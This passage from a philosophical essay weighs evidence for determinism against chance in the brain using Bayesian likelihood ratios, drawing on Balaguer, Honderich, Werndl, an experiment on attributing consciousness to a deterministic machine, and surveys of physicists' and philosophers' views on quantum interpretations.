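| Even | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 to 1 for chance |
| Even | 0.6 | 0.6 | Even |
| Even | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 to 2 for determinism |
| 4 to 1 for determinism | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 to 1 for determinism |

Choosing among these rows is hard because determinism alone implies nothing about how well hidden the causes are. Dora might reach 0.3 by starting with a 1/4 chance that some important causes are beyond the reach of the instruments. She thinks accuracy would level off with probability 0.9 if they are, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The total is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

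After the result, Dora should be less confident of determinism and should change her mind about which kind is likely. If determinism is true, the probability that important causes are out of reach has risen from 1/4 to 3/4, because that possibility contributed 0.225 of the 0.3.

Dora could protect her view by saying from the start that levelling off is just as likely under determinism as under chance. But then continued improvement would also be equally likely under both, so it could not support determinism. She would lose the support her original numbers gave, with continued improvement having a probability of 0.7 under determinism and 0.4 under chance, or odds of seven to four in her favour.

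Repeating the experiment with the same kind of instruments would add less evidence than the first run did. Suppose Ian reaches 0.6 in a similar way, with a 5/8 chance that enough randomness reaches perception to hold accuracy down. If a second laboratory gets the same result with such instruments, the odds for chance rise from 2 to one to about 2.4 to one, rather than doubling to 4 to one. With these numbers, the odds can never exceed 2.5 to one, however many laboratories repeat the work, because they would all miss the causes that these instruments cannot detect. A new kind of instrument could do more to settle the question than another thousand recordings with the old one.

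### When a failed search counts

Failing to find a hidden cause can be evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose a search would find the cause with probability *d* if it existed, and would never report a cause that didn't exist. The search is then certain to fail if there is no cause, and fails with probability 1 − *d* if there is one, so a failure multiplies the odds against the cause by 1/(1 − *d*). That factor is 20 for a search that would find an existing cause 95% of the time, but only about 1.1 for one that would find it 10% of the time.

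Physicists have had to make this kind of judgment about dark matter, the unseen material that most of them think explains the motions of galaxies. One candidate is the weakly interacting massive particle (WIMP), which several experiments have looked for without success. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,675 people, mostly readers of *Physics Magazine*, about this and other open questions. No single candidate dominated the answers, and the researchers suggest that the failed searches have reduced confidence in WIMPs. But 53.4% of respondents still chose some form of dark matter. The searches counted against WIMPs because physicists had worked out where they should appear, but counted much less against dark matter in general.

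The same is true of hidden causes in the brain. If someone claims that the strength of alpha waves determines whether a person sees a faint patch, researchers can measure alpha waves and show that it doesn't. If the claim is only that some hidden cause determines it, nobody can calculate *d*, and failing to find the cause is only weak evidence against the claim. A determinist who wants experimental support therefore has to name particular causes and accept that experiments may rule them out.

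### Honderich's induction

Honderich thinks ordinary life supplies strong evidence for determinism. In a passage that Balaguer quotes, Honderich writes that, choices aside, his life consists of "nothing but events that we take to have fundamental explanations". He concludes that no general proposition of interest has greater inductive support than the claim that all events, including choices, have such explanations.

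Honderich cites events that "we take to have" complete explanations. This weakens his argument, because assuming that an explanation exists is weaker evidence than finding it. Balaguer therefore objects that the argument counts disputed cases, such as coin tosses and infections, as confirmed ones.

Balaguer considers two replies. Determinists used to argue that large things must behave deterministically because the small things they consist of do. He answers that we have no more reason to believe that small things behave deterministically than that large ones do. Determinists might also claim that whenever people look for a deterministic explanation, they find one. Balaguer says this is false, and that for many of these events nobody knows how to begin constructing one. He makes the same objection to an inductive argument for virtual determinism, since nobody has shown that one outcome of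 a coin toss or a decision is always overwhelmingly likely.

Likelihood ratios help show how much Honderich's evidence still supports determinism. A spoon staying on the table is almost certain under determinism, but also if particles behave randomly, because their random motions average out. A lifetime of such observations therefore barely changes the odds of determinism. An infection doesn't change them much either, because people rarely know enough to explain it fully, whether or not it was determined.

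Each discovery of a new predictor of perception is weak evidence for determinism. Such discoveries are somewhat more probable if everything has a determining cause than if much of the variation in perception is due to chance, but an indeterminist also expects many of them.

Honderich's generalization also extends to the cases he set aside. This matters more for brains than for spoons, because a neuron close to its firing threshold can turn a molecular event into a spike, and a spoon has nothing comparable. Evidence about objects like spoons, which average out small disturbances, is therefore a poor guide to brains, which sometimes amplify them.

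### Support from a wider theory

If two models give the same probabilities for every available observation, their likelihood ratio on those observations is 1, so the observations don't favor either model. Werndl (2013) argues in *On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models* that we can still have a reason to prefer one, because evidence about other things may support it indirectly.

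Her later article *Determinism and Indeterminism* explains this with an example from physics. Galileo's theory was about bodies moving on Earth, and Kepler's was about planets. Nobody could derive facts about planets from Galileo's theory, so those facts didn't support it directly. But Newton's mechanics accounts for both theories, so observations of planets support Newton's mechanics and, through it, Galileo's theory. A rival that made the same predictions as Galileo's, but didn't follow from Newton's mechanics or any other general theory, would not get this support.

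Werndl then applies the idea to a simple model of the temperature in London. If today's temperature is *m* degrees, between 0 and 30, tomorrow's is

4*m*(1 − *m*/30).

Suppose daily temperatures follow a deterministic rule, under which a day at 10 degrees is followed by one at 26.7 and then one at 11.9. If a meteorologist can only tell which of eight suitably chosen ranges the temperature is in, a random model makes exactly the same predictions. In that model, each range is followed by one of two ranges, sometimes including itself, with equal probability. Werndl thinks meteorologists should prefer the deterministic rule if they could derive it, but not the random model, from the well-confirmed theory of fluids.

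In terms of Bayes's rule, the wider theory changes the odds before anyone looks at the thermometer. The theory of fluids also supports the random model's predictions, since anyone can derive the model's probabilities by grouping the temperatures into ranges. But it does not support the further claim, which a determinist denies, that the next day's temperature depends on nothing more precise than those ranges.

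The argument is convincing where the wider theory is clearly deterministic, as in the Newtonian cases Werndl mainly discusses. It may also help explain why determinism once seemed so secure. The historian of science Marij van Strien points out that some nineteenth-century physicists knew of equations that allowed more than one future, yet still believed nature was deterministic. She concludes that they treated determinism as a presupposition of science. Werndl thinks they did so probably in part because deterministic equations had been so successful.

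For the brain, the wider theory is quantum mechanics, but it doesn't settle whether synapses involve objective chance or hidden causes. A model with objective chance can follow from textbook quantum mechanics, and a model with hidden causes can follow from Bohm's theory, yet both theories make the same predictions about the molecules in a synapse. If physicists confirmed that wave functions collapse at random, that would be indirect evidence for chance in synapses, even if nobody had tested a brain.

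### Simplicity

When observations cannot decide between two models, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Statisticians make this preference precise with measures such as the Akaike information criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A model with more parameters scores better only if its improved fit outweighs the larger subtraction.

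The doubling map shows why this doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose the record contains a thousand results. A fair coin gives any particular record a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so its score is the natural logarithm of that, about −693. The deterministic model has one parameter, its starting number, which can be chosen to fit any such record perfectly, so it scores 0 − 1 = −1. It would score far higher than the coin whatever the results were.

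But to fit the record, the starting number needs a thousand correct binary digits, one for each result, so it contains the whole record. If we count those digits instead of treating the number as one parameter, the deterministic and random models each need a thousand bits to specify what happened. The criterion was not designed for a parameter that can store all the data.

Simplicity gives no clear answer in physics either, because people count different things when they judge it. The philosopher Décio Krause defends the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach, as "the simplest we have", according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. A supporter of many worlds could answer that a single equation with no collapse is simpler, and a critic could object to all the extra worlds.

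Bayes's rule favors one kind of simplicity. A hypothesis that makes a few definite predictions gives each of them a high probability, so it gains a lot of support if they come true. A vague hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible results and gains little from any of them. "A hidden cause somewhere determines each experience" and "chance affects experience somehow" are both vague in this way.

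### The feeling that one could have chosen otherwise

When choosing a cola over a root beer, many people feel that they could have chosen the root beer. Balaguer defines torn decisions by what they feel like, so people know from experience that they make such decisions, but he doesn't think experience shows whether the decisions are undetermined.

He distinguishes two sets of probabilities. One depends only on the person's conscious reasons and thoughts. If these favour neither drink, each has a probability of about one half. The other depends on the complete state of the world at the moment of choice. These probabilities might also be equal, or an unconscious compulsion might have raised the probability of cola to 0.8, or an earlier brain event might have raised it to 1. The conscious reasons are equally balanced in all three cases, so the choice could feel equally open.

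The likelihood ratio for this feeling is therefore close to 1. To raise it, an indeterminist would need a reason to think people would be less likely to have the feeling if their decisions were determined. Researchers could look for one by asking people how open each decision felt and checking whether the decisions that felt most open were also the hardest to predict from brain recordings. Even if they were, the feeling might reflect deterministic competition between brain processes.

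### Intuitions about determined minds

Some people may resist determinism because they find it hard to believe that a determined being could be conscious. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, studied this by having participants read about a sophisticated humanoid machine that behaved almost exactly like a person. The machine's behaviour was deterministic in one version and not in another. Participants then rated the statement that the machine probably had a conscious mental life from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

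| Experiment | People compared | Average rating, deterministic machine | Average rating, indeterministic machine | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 2.54 | 4.17 | 20% |
| 2 | 79 | 2.71 | 3.98 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 152 | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3% |

The question in the first experiment mentioned conscious decisions as well as seeing colours and feeling emotions. The second experiment left decisions out, and the difference remained, so it didn't depend only on what people think about decision-making. The difference was much smaller in the third experiment (*p* = 0.039). Describing the machine as predictable and controllable, rather than as deterministic, had no significant effect.

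Björnsson and Shepherd compared statistical models of why the description mattered, scoring each on how well it fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. In the best model, determinism lowered people's ratings of things such as the machine's free will or its knowledge of right and wrong, which in turn affected how conscious they thought it was. This model scored about 2.5 points better than the best model in which determinism directly affected how conscious people thought the machine was. On the scale the researchers used, a difference of 2 to 6 points is "positive" evidence and more than 10 is "very strong". A difference of 2.5 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 3.5.

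The wording may explain much of the result. Participants read that the deterministic machine would behave in exactly the same way every time it received exactly the same inputs. Determinism doesn't imply this. A deterministic person who hears the same joke twice may laugh only the first time, because hearing it changed their brain. The participants may have pictured a rigid machine that never learns, and Björnsson and Shepherd themselves suggest that the machine may have seemed simplistic.

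Whatever explains these ratings, they are evidence about how people think, and people could have the same intuitions in a deterministic world. The claim that earlier states determine experience also assumes that experience exists. Someone who feels that a determined being couldn't really taste coffee needs a separate argument, because people would be about as likely to have that feeling whether or not it is correct.

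### Expert opinion

An expert's opinion is good evidence if the expert would probably have reached a different opinion had the facts been different. A doctor's opinion that a leg is broken usually meets this condition, because the X-ray would have looked different if the leg were sound. Opinions about which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct meet it less well, because the main interpretations predict broadly the same results.

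Poll results also vary greatly with who answers. *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2013) polled people at a conference in Traunkirchen, and none of them chose Bohm's theory. *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Norsen and Nelson, 2013) put the same questions to people at a conference in Bielefeld, and a large majority chose it. Norsen and Nelson point out that several of the Bielefeld organizers were prominent supporters of Bohm's theory, and conclude that such polls mainly reveal whom the organizers invited. The table adds two other polls reviewed in *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025) and a *Nature* survey reported by *Scientific American*.

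| Poll | Respondents | Copenhagen | Bohm's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland workshop, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 8% |
| Traunkirchen conference, 2011 | 33 | 42% | 0% |
| Bielefeld conference, 2013 | 76 | 4% | 63% |
| Eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 2% |
| *Nature*'s survey, 2025 | More than 1,100 | 36% | 7% |

Another 15% of *Nature*'s respondents preferred many worlds, which is deterministic, and 4% preferred theories in which wave functions collapse by themselves. Of those who preferred Copenhagen, 63% thought the wave function was only information about the probabilities of measurement results, so we can't count everyone who prefers Copenhagen as a believer in objective chance. Only 24% of all respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct, while others considered it adequate or sometimes useful.

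Jedlička and colleagues asked 38 researchers in the Czech Republic about randomness. More than 60% said it was a fundamental concept in nature, and few chose "hidden determinism". In the earlier Traunkirchen poll, 64% called it fundamental and nobody chose hidden determinism, but several people said that randomness was "only apparent". *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics* (2016) explains that this is the natural answer for someone who believes in many worlds. So a poll that counted only "hidden determinism" would miss some determinists. In the Traunkirchen poll, 58% also said that personal philosophical prejudice plays a large role in the choice of interpretation.

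Philosophers tend to favour different interpretations of quantum mechanics from most physicists. Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 22% of the 556 who answered a question about quantum mechanics accepted or leaned towards hidden variables, 19% towards many worlds, 17% towards collapse and 13% towards an epistemic view, on which the theory describes only what people know. Thirty-eight percent gave some other answer.

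None of the survey's 100 questions asked whether determinism is true, but some came close:

- **Physicalism about the mind** had the support of 52%, against 32% for non-physicalism. Support for the dependence thesis is probably higher, since many dualists accept it too.
- **Free will** divided philosophers into 59% compatibilists, 19% libertarians and 11% who thought there is none. Compatibilism leaves open whether determinism is true.
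- **The principle of sufficient reason**, roughly that everything has an explanation, seemed true to 36% and false to 46%. Someone could reject it because the universe's first state has no explanation, and still think that everything since then was determined.

The available reports of neuroscientists' opinions are mostly about free will rather than determinism. *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, a 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, reports that many cognitive neuroscientists, including some who once denied free will, now doubt the supposed evidence against it, such as studies that predict choices from earlier brain activity. The article argues that neuroscientists should demand strong evidence because the subject matters so much to people. The stakes may be a good reason to want high odds before telling the public that free will doesn't exist,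 but they don't change how probable a brain recording is under determinism or under chance.
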